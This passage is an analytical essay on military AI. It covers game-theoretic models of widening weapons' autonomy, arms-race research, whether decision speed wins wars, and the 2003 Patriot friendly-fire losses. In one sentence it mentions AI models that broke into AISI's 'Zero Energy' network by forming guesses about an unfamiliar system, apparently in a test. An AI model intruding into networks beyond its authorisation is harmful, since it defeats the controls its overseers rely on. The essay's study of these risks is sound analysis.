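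| Costs | Wide against narrow | Narrow against wide | Both wide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, x = 1 | 2 | −5 | −2 | Both go wide and each loses 2 |
| a = 4, x = 0.5 | −1 | −5 | −4.5 | Both stay narrow if they trust each other, and otherwise both go wide |
| a = 6, x = 0.5 | −3 | −5 | −6.5 | Both stay narrow |

When the harm from accidents is set at 1, each side does better by automating widely whatever the other does, so both end up at −2 when they could both have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is set at 6, each side does better by staying narrow whatever the other does. If its rival automates widely, a side loses 5 by staying narrow and would lose 6.5 by doing the same as its rival.

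One side's automation changes the other's best choice in only one of the three cases, when the loss from accidents is 4. Neither side then wants to widen its machines' authority alone, because it would lose 1. But if the rival has already done so, a side loses 4.5 by following and 5 by holding back. A planner in this case could truthfully say that the enemy forced him to widen his machines' authority. When the loss from accidents is 1, he would have widened it anyway.

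In a fourth combination, where a is 2 and x is 4, the rival's automation becomes a reason for restraint. Going wide against a narrow rival gains 1, but going wide against a wide rival loses 6, while holding back loses 5. The danger is that each side will try to go wide first and leave the other to hold back, as in the game of chicken.

The "must" in the argument therefore holds only if l is greater than a + x. A commander who knows that the enemy has automated knows which column of the table he is in, but not the values in it. Whether l is large in real wars is a separate question.

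The model also leaves out real commanders' option to make a narrow system faster. Suppose both navies switch their close-range guns to automatic, and this cuts l from 5 to 1.5 and g from 3 to 0.5. Even with the harm from an accident set as low as 1 and x at 1, both sides now do best by staying narrow.

### Which case do researchers expect?

Most recent formal work is about races to build more powerful AI, not about how much authority to give weapons, but the two problems have the same structure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows a country's progress, a country that does more of it than its rival falls behind, so both cut it to the minimum.

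That result comes largely from the formula leaving out harm from accidents, which is like setting a and x to zero. A country that slowed down would lose under this formula even if it did not care about its rival. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a later one. That may describe how governments think, but it fits poorly with a weapon that could hit friendly troops on its first day of use.

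*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that because such AI would endanger its own makers, states face a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, in which either both cooperate or both race, as in the case above where accidents cost 4. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is over the size of the accident cost, which nobody has measured for superintelligence, whereas armed forces can at least test a drone.

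*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put players into such a race, using a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always unsafe earn 2 points each per round, compared with 1 each for two who are always safe, but they also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent, even though the unsafe choice still earns more in each round.

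The study's headline finding is that falling behind makes players less careful. That fits the worry about military competition, but points in a game are a weak stand-in for a war. The game's designers also chose payoffs that made the unsafe move tempting.

The advice a defence minister gets from an AI model may depend on which company supplies it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, includes one in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. These are single answers to one short text, so they are weak evidence of how either model generally behaves.

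### Authority that a rival cannot see

In the trust case, a commander must choose before knowing what the rival has done. Let p be the probability that the rival has gone wide. Staying narrow then has an expected loss of 5p. Going wide has a loss of 1 if the rival is narrow and 4.5 if it is wide, so its expected loss is 1 + 3.5p. Staying narrow is better as long as p is below two-thirds.

Small changes in the assumed losses move that threshold a long way. If the loss from accidents is 3.2 instead of 4, the commander should widen his machines' authority as soon as p passes about 13 per cent, even though the rival has probably not widened its own at that point.

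Leaders have little evidence for estimating p. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that autonomy is essentially software, and switching it on might take no more than ticking a box on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, so counting weapons, the usual method of arms control, doesn't show how much authority they have. No state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons, and even if one did, it could change the settings back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify".

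Access to the software would not settle the matter either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An inspector might confirm that a planning agent needs a general's approval and still not know what the agent would recommend in a crisis.

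Secrecy also undermines agreements when accidents do little damage. Suppose both sides agree to keep their systems' authority narrow, face the same choice every year, and value each year's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If one side cheats, it gains 2 a year until the other notices, after which both widen authority and lose 2 a year. A side that expects to be caught after one year does better to keep the agreement, but if it could hide its cheating for seven years, it would do better to break it.

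Altmann and Sauer proposed a partial remedy in which each weapon would keep a tamper-resistant record of the data it exchanged with its operators. A state accused of illegal use would give the encrypted record to an international body. This would make cheating riskier, but it works only after a weapon has been used, so it would not help a commander learn beforehand whether an adversary's drones need approval to fire.

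### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the wider problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and their responses may leave everyone worse off. For example, a navy might let its long-range missiles fire automatically because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour sees that these missiles could shoot down its patrol aircraft without warning, and automates its own missiles, even though neither state wants a war.

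In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) calls Robert Work's question about rivals who "go to Terminators" a classic security dilemma. But he also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure is not always bad for a state, because a frightened rival may be deterred. Competition can be rational even when the rival will respond. In the model, this corresponds to a large g.

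Automation deters a rival, however, only if the rival believes the weapons are automated. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's imagined version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba have autonomous weapons that will fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. In theory, this leaves the choice of war to Moscow. But Moscow might think the Americans were bluffing, because they would have no way to prove that the weapons were switched on.

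Because a machine's authority is hidden, a state cannot easily prove how narrow or wide it is. A state that has kept it narrow therefore gets little credit for restraint, while one that has widened it may suffer the accidents without getting the deterrence. Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examined how two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control, could affect arms races and crises. GovAI's summary of his talk on the article, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, shows that he treated the two as separate questions. A rival can often observe speed in an exercise but can rarely observe who holds the authority to fire.

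### When more information raises the danger

The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that sharing some kinds of information makes the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster.

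Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and μ is less than e × n, where n is the number of teams, then:

Probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, the probability is 50 per cent. With five teams, it rises to 80 per cent. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers it to zero, because the advantage of winning no longer justifies any cut in safety.

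When the two fully hostile teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, each settles on a moderate level of safety, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if each team learns its own skill, or if both learn everyone's. When skills are public, a leading team with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

This is consistent with the value of trust in the two-player model, because Armstrong and colleagues were describing knowledge of how capable each team is, while trust depends on knowledge of what each side has chosen. So a state that shows its rival how it tests and supervises its weapons could reduce the danger, while leaked evidence that the rival is about to catch up could increase it. The race model also ends when one team wins, whereas a commander can widen or narrow a drone's authority every day.

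### Is it an arms race?

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for this competition. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 per cent. Bloomberg Government found that AI research made up about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed force that learns to use the technology best gains the advantage.

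Scharre is right about spending, but budgets are a poor measure of authority. A general can double the number of target types that a drone may attack without buying anything. Scharre accepts that the danger does not depend on whether the competition is called an arms race. He fears that it will accelerate combat beyond human control, and that armed forces will skip tests to field their systems first.

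Skipped tests raise the harm from accidents in the model without anyone noticing. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. That pressure came from a funding deadline, but an enemy's progress could create it too. Commanders might then field a weapon whose accidents do 4 units of harm while believing the figure is 1.

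The label also affects beliefs. Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it may encourage rivals to cut corners. Hegseth has since said that "military AI is going to be a race", as quoted by Lawfare. That remark would give a Chinese planner reason to think it more likely that American machines already have wide authority. There is also no agreed way to tell who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that there are enough statistics to support any story if they are selected carefully.

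### Slow or unreliable rivals

Robert Work worried about machines that decide faster "even if they're bad". In the model, bad decisions by a rival's machines usually reduce the pressure to copy them. If the machines waste half their missiles on decoys, the loss from being outpaced, l, might fall from 5 to 2.5. With a and x both at 1, a side that gives its machines narrow authority would still do better by widening it. If the rival's machines waste 70 per cent, l falls to 1.5 and that side does better by keeping the authority narrow.

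A rival's faulty machines can also harm a side by accident, for example by sinking one of its ships. If such accidents are equally likely whether that side gives its machines narrow or wide authority, they lower both numbers in the right-hand column of the table by the same amount and leave the best choice unchanged. The risk is still a good reason to keep ships at a distance and telephone lines open. If wide authority would lead that side's machines to answer an accident with an attack, the rival's unreliability raises x, which is a reason to keep authority narrow.

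Slow automation creates a different pressure by letting one side cover more ground with fewer people, as with drones that patrol for a week without operators. The other side can respond with more drones, more operators or better sensors, and only some of those responses require giving its AI wider authority.

Leaders' beliefs about how well military AI works may matter more than how well it actually works. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A government that overrates its rival's AI overestimates l, and one that overrates its own underestimates a. Both errors favour granting AI broad authority. Horowitz expects "trust gaps" later, when systems work better than people believe and commanders may hold back too much. He also notes that armed forces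 want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control of escalation, which are restraints that models of races tend to neglect.

The pressure is probably strongest on the side that thinks it is losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz similarly expects that the more confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the fewer risks they will take with AI. He concedes that there is almost no evidence yet, and his claim is only about nuclear systems.

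If the same holds for conventional forces, one confident side could keep both from widening their AI's authority. In the trust case, with accidents at 4 and x at 0.5, suppose one side's defences are so strong that it would lose only 2 if outpaced. It stays narrow whatever its rival does, because by going wide it would lose at least 1 against a narrow rival and 4.5 against a wide one. A weaker rival that understands this has no reason to go wide either, since it would lose 1 by doing so alone.

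## Does deciding faster win wars?

A commander should fear a faster enemy only if speed wins battles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects it to. In September 2026 he told an Air Force conference that the advantage will go to whoever can "see first", then understand, decide and act first (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He added that the winner must also be "a learning organization", a kind of speed measured in weeks or months.

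Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, said at an event reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* that an enemy who decides faster will probably gain momentum even if the decisions are imperfect.

### Air combat

The best-known evidence for machine speed comes from dogfights, in which two fighters manoeuvre within sight of each other. In August 2020 DARPA ended its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The winner, Falco, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in what DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) called a "limited environment". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reported that the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent, also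 beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

A jet did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet:

Damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

An opponent 500 feet away took damage at a rate of 1 per second, and one 1,750 feet away at half that rate, so holding the cone steady for a fraction of a second longer could decide a fight. Heron's lead developer said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that Falco, the winning agent, adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many competitors, including Lockheed's agent, did so 50 times. He credited smoother control for Falco's better aim. Both rates are faster than a human pilot can manage, but past a certain point accuracy mattered more than extra speed.

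The contest left out much of real air combat. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, and each fight was one against one, with guns only. The pilot felt no g-forces, and he said Falco exploited habits he had learned from training rules that keep jets 500 feet apart. He did have an advantage in that he could learn from one fight to the next, while the agents could not.

Some of these gaps have since closed. An AI agent first flew a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in late 2022. Its opponents were simulated, and DARPA (2023) noted some differences from the earlier computer results. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot and came within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles an hour, an officer said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). If that was their closing speed, the jets were 1.1 seconds from a collision. Who won is classified, according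 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

In April 2026 the AI used an infrared sensor to find a real aircraft, a T-38 jet, instead of receiving simulated target data. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). An intercept here meant flying into a good position, which is easier than winning a fight against someone who is trying to escape. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying specially modified F-16s from the regular fleet, and quoted a programme manager as saying that "many hard questions remain" about trusting such systems in real combat. Tests with several aircraft at long range are still to come.

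Even a perfect dogfighting agent would need little authority. The simulated fights lasted at most 300 seconds and had one opponent. DARPA wants the AI to fly and shoot while the pilot supervises several aircraft as a battle manager, so a person would still decide which fights to enter.

### Missiles, drones and launchers that drive away

Speed also helps a ship under missile attack, where a person may have only seconds to decide. Suppose ten missiles approach and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the ship has time for only one shot at each missile, three get through on average. If its computer is fast enough to detect the misses and fire once more at each remaining missile, on average 0.9 get through and the ship uses 13 interceptors.

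A slower ship could get the same protection by firing two interceptors at every missile straight away, but it would use 20, leaving it with seven fewer than the faster ship for the next attack. The same reasoning applies to a base defending itself against a large group of drones.

Some targets on land also disappear quickly. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could fire a Scud missile and drive the launcher away within minutes. American and allied aircraft hunted the launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's own postwar survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

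A simple model shows how much speed helps against such launchers. Suppose they stay in place for ten minutes on average, and the chance that one is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10). The headquarters whose software cut its decision loop from 13 minutes to about 3 would catch 73 per cent of launchers instead of 27 per cent. Removing the two-minute human approval would raise the share to 90 per cent.

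That gain is the strongest reason outside missile defence to remove the approval step. But an officer who had studied the area beforehand and needed only 30 seconds to approve would catch 85 per cent, so the headquarters would get most of the benefit by preparing the officer and keeping the approval step.

### What Boyd meant by orientation

Advocates of speed usually cite John Boyd, whose ideas began with the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster than the American F-86 and had several other advantages. Boyd thought the F-86 did well because its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view and its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvres more quickly. Training is a rival explanation, because Soviet veterans flying the same MiGs did better than the inexperienced Chinese and North Korean pilots.

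Boyd later put orientation at the centre of his theory. Orientation is how people use their experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they observe. In a 1987 briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes what people notice, decide and do.

Sceptics argue that a decision is only as good as the picture it rests on, and that repeating the decision cycle faster does not by itself correct a wrong picture. For example, a missile battery that mistakes wooden decoys for launchers will waste its missiles ten times as quickly if it fires ten times as often. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) similarly concludes that decision advantage "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation".

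Supporters of speed can reply that faster cycles, which Boyd wanted for his own side, give a commander more chances to find out that he is wrong. Whether this is true depends on how soon the results become visible. A ship's crew sees within seconds whether an interceptor has hit. A planner who bombs a suspected command bunker may not learn for weeks that it was empty, and could meanwhile order a hundred more strikes based on the same false assumption.

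### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which roughly correspond to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a nearby clinic.

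In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI increases the importance of people in war. They treat prediction and human judgment as complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Similarly, AI makes prediction easier, so armed forces will make many more predictions, and someone must decide what each one is worth. In war the data are often poor and the judgments difficult, so people become harder to replace.

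The two had set out where this leaves machines in Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020):

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to define** | Machines do better, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with mistakes in targeting |
| **Goals hard to define** | People and machines work together, as in planning | People do better, as in strategy |

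Missile defence at sea probably belongs at the top left, because radar supplies good data and the goal of protecting the ship is clear. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one human decision can cover many situations when people can state their judgment precisely beforehand, which is how standing authority works. A drone group ordered to clear a village has a short, clear order but poor information about who is a fighter, so it belongs at the top right, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect mistakes.

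Advocates of speed can object that good judgment may come too late, as when a missile hits a ship before its captain has decided how to respond. This objection is sound for missile defense, but a campaign planner usually has time to wait for good judgment.

An advocate can also argue that machines may learn to judge. Keith Dear, who ran a Fujitsu research centre, argued at the event with Jones that if AI applies the laws of war better than people do, it becomes unethical not to delegate authority to it. He expects machines to surpass people as they have in stock trading, and called keeping a person in the loop once AI reaches human level "a choice to lose". Stock trading, however, fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's top left box, since price data is plentiful and the goal is profit. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, replied that a machine would need extremely reliable and up-to-date data to replace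 a commander's thinking.

### Guessing what has not happened before

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war requires abduction, or finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, while machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. They hold that neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power will not make AI good at command, even in small battles.

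Suppose an enemy column stops just short of a bridge. Most columns in the records that stopped there had run out of fuel, so an inductive system predicts a fuel shortage. An officer hears that the enemy has also moved boats to a quiet stretch of the river 20 kilometres away. She guesses that the column is a distraction from a crossing there, although the records contain no such case.

The weakest premise is that AI can only generalise in this simple way. The models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network had no planned way in, so they presumably had to form and test guesses about an unfamiliar system. That is evidence against a permanent limit, but weaker evidence that AI could do a general's job, because an attacker learns almost at once whether a guess about a network was right, while an enemy in war tries to hide it.

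Hunter and Bowen's critics go further, arguing in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, even though people often cannot understand its most decisive recommendations. If such advice were reliably better than a general's, the case for following it would be strong. But a commander who cannot understand a plan also has trouble noticing that it rests on a false report, and few wars provide enough comparable decisions to measure how well the AI performs.

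### Tactics and attrition

The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued since the 1990s that victory depends heavily on force employment, his term for how an army uses its troops and weapons. Soldiers who spread out, hide and combine infantry, tanks and artillery can survive weapons that would destroy a careless force. He reasons that if two armies with similar equipment get very different results, equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

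Biddle's best-known example is the 1991 battle of 73 Easting, in which American tanks destroyed much of an Iraqi armoured brigade with very few losses. Thermal sights let the American crews see and shoot first, as Caine would want. But Biddle found in computer simulations of the battle that American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided the mistakes they had actually made, such as preparing their positions poorly. The Americans won easily with superior technology because the Iraqis had exposed themselves to it.

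Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in 2022 but failed against deep, well-prepared defences in the south the next year. Weapons on both sides had changed much less than the results. Critics can answer that drones have since become far more numerous and deadly, which makes hiding harder.

Caine used Ukraine to show what new technology can do. He said that in some places a new Russian recruit survives as little as 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the front, and he attributed this to cheap precision weapons that troops had received fast, adapted quickly and used in large numbers. The first two causes concern how quickly an army learns and the third concerns quantity, and none of them depends on removing a person from the decision to fire.

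Killing faster has also not brought a quick victory in Ukraine. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russian troops had advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day in their main offensives since early 2024. Even at 70 metres a day, an army needs about two weeks to cover a kilometre. Supplies, recruits and the willingness to accept losses matter greatly in a war this slow, although a faster drone may still save the soldiers it protects.

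### When something else limits the pace

An army's rate of attack depends on its scarcest resource:

Strikes a day = the smallest of (targets found, targets approved, munitions available)

Suppose a force finds 1,000 targets a day, its officers approve 800, and it has 300 munitions. It can make 300 strikes. Dropping human approval would give it more targets to choose from but no more strikes. If it had 900 munitions, dropping approval would raise the number of strikes from 800 to 900.

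Dropping approval can even reduce the number of useful strikes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and the officers reject 80 of these along with 120 good ones. Of the 800 they approve, 20 are wrong. If the force picks 300 at random from the approved list, about 7 or 8 strikes hit wrong targets. If it picks 300 at random from the full list, about 30 do, so the force loses more than 22 useful strikes.

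AI can usefully rank the targets so that the 300 munitions go to the most important ones, and it can do this equally well with the 800 targets that officers have approved. The case for automation is stronger if targets vanish while they wait for approval, as mobile launchers do, because the approval step then leaves fewer targets to hit.

### The 2026 war against Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, used the Maven Smart System, and Pentagon leaders have since praised the system's contribution, according to Harper. US Central Command said its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In April, Caine put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

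The opening day was therefore about three times as intense as the average. Planners had presumably prepared many of those first targets in advance, so the day's total is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could choose new ones. A commentator for the Lowy Institute claims that Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without loss of judgment, but cites no measurement. Even if the claim is right, the force would need ten times as many aircraft, crews and munitions to carry out ten times as many strikes.

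The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and badly damaged the country's navy and air defences. It did not bring down the government, and Iran kept firing missiles and drones and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April stopped the main campaign, but Harper still described the conflict as ongoing in June, when a drone boat rescued two American helicopter pilots near Oman. The pace of the strikes may well have increased the military damage, but it did not settle the political dispute. No public evidence separates the effect of AI from that of American and Israeli air superiority.

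On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. According to the newspaper, officers had relied on outdated information that showed the school as part of the neighbouring naval base.

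No published finding has established that AI software chose the school or influenced the decision to strike it. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled targeting because the software leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was general and does not show what happened at Minab.

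If the reported cause is right, the error was in what Boyd called orientation, and a faster decision would have sent the missile to the same building sooner. Because the school could not move, a planner could have spent an hour comparing the record with a recent satellite picture. At an hour each, checking 1,000 targets would take 25 people five eight-hour days. The United States chose when the war began, so it could have done these checks beforehand.

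AI might also have helped prevent the mistake. Software can compare old and new pictures of every building on a list and flag the ones that have changed. That would use a machine's speed to check more targets, without giving it any authority to attack them.

### Which battles turn on seconds

The value of speed varies with the kind of fighting.

| Kind of combat | Typical time to decide | What usually limits success |
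|---|---|---|
| Defence against fast missiles | Seconds | Reaction time and number of interceptors |
| Dogfight | Seconds | Aim, position and reaction time |
| Defence against many drones at once | Seconds to minutes | Reaction time and ammunition |
| Attack on a mobile launcher | Minutes | Finding it before it moves |
| Bombing of fixed sites | Days | Correct information, aircraft and munitions |
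| Clearing a town | Hours to weeks | Telling fighters from civilians, and troops to hold ground |
| Campaign of attrition | Months | Supplies, recruits and political support |

Seconds often decide the result in the first three rows, where there are few kinds of target and the machine's task ends with the attack. Minutes matter against a mobile launcher, but a prepared officer can still approve many of the strikes. In the last three rows, an extra minute for approval rarely decides whether an army wins or loses.

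Broad authority would matter most in the last three rows, where targets vary and operations are long. The speed argument for it therefore depends on seconds deciding that kind of fighting too, but almost all the evidence for speed comes from the first three rows. Jammed radio links and unforeseen situations are separate arguments for broad authority.

Dear would reply that all combat will speed up as AI improves, making campaign planning as urgent as stopping a missile. Some planning will certainly become faster. But a ship sailing at 20 knots still needs more than nine days to cover the 4,500 nautical miles from San Diego to Japan, and finishing the plan in a second instead of an hour will not get it there noticeably sooner.

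## Does wider machine authority cause more friendly fire?

Missile defence is the best case for letting a computer fire, but the computer also has to tell missiles from friendly aircraft. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. These are among the best-documented cases of friendly fire by a highly automated weapon.

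Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, but many fly in the lower airspace that Patriot defends. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

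### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it heading for the Patriot's crew. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. A British board of inquiry found several causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

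Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missile models from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

The second check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft to transmit an identifying code. The Tornado's encrypted IFF passed a test before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment.

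The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to a US report cited by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

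The Royal Air Force decided that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every type of IFF failure.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, Hawley writes. A unit could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to let people check again before each attack.

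On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available one fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News.

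The director had unknowingly given permission to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the new safeguard depended on him being aware of the mode.

Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed and considered this blame hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In a 1992 paper, he had warned about over-reliance on automation in air defence.

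### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's performance for the Pentagon and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

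When friendly flights far outnumber real targets, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of engagements. Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. But because there were only nine real targets, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. Had it faced 900 missiles with the same number of friendly flights and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent.

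The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq. It called for more operator control, better data links and protected corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces the Patriot losses back to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

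The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, reacted more drastically after the F/A-18 was lost. It barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles. Hawley thought the rule was often impractical, because a ballistic missile may arrive before permission does. Removing the units' authority prevented more friendly fire, but it was only luck that no one on the ground died because of the rule.

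Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had improved its training but had not lengthened it much. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. In his experience, a system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. By that standard, the minute that the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado was not much of a safeguard.

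### How many wrong shots before someone stops it?

The 2003 cases involved one aircraft each. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) was more concerned about a machine that repeats its mistake. He defined damage potential as the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, targets, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long people take to stop it.

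For a weapon whose attacks are all wrong once it fails, the number of wrong attacks is:

Wrong engagements = engagements per minute × minutes to detect and halt

A battery that makes 4 wrong engagements a minute and takes 5 minutes to stop will make 20, or 12 if it has only 12 interceptors. If its crew can stop it in one minute, it will make 4. A person who must approve each shot, and who learns of the first mistake before approving the next, can limit the total to 1.

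These figures assume that friendly targets are always available and that someone eventually recognises the fault. Recognising the fault can take up most of the elapsed time. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley believes the launch crew was not certain what it had hit.

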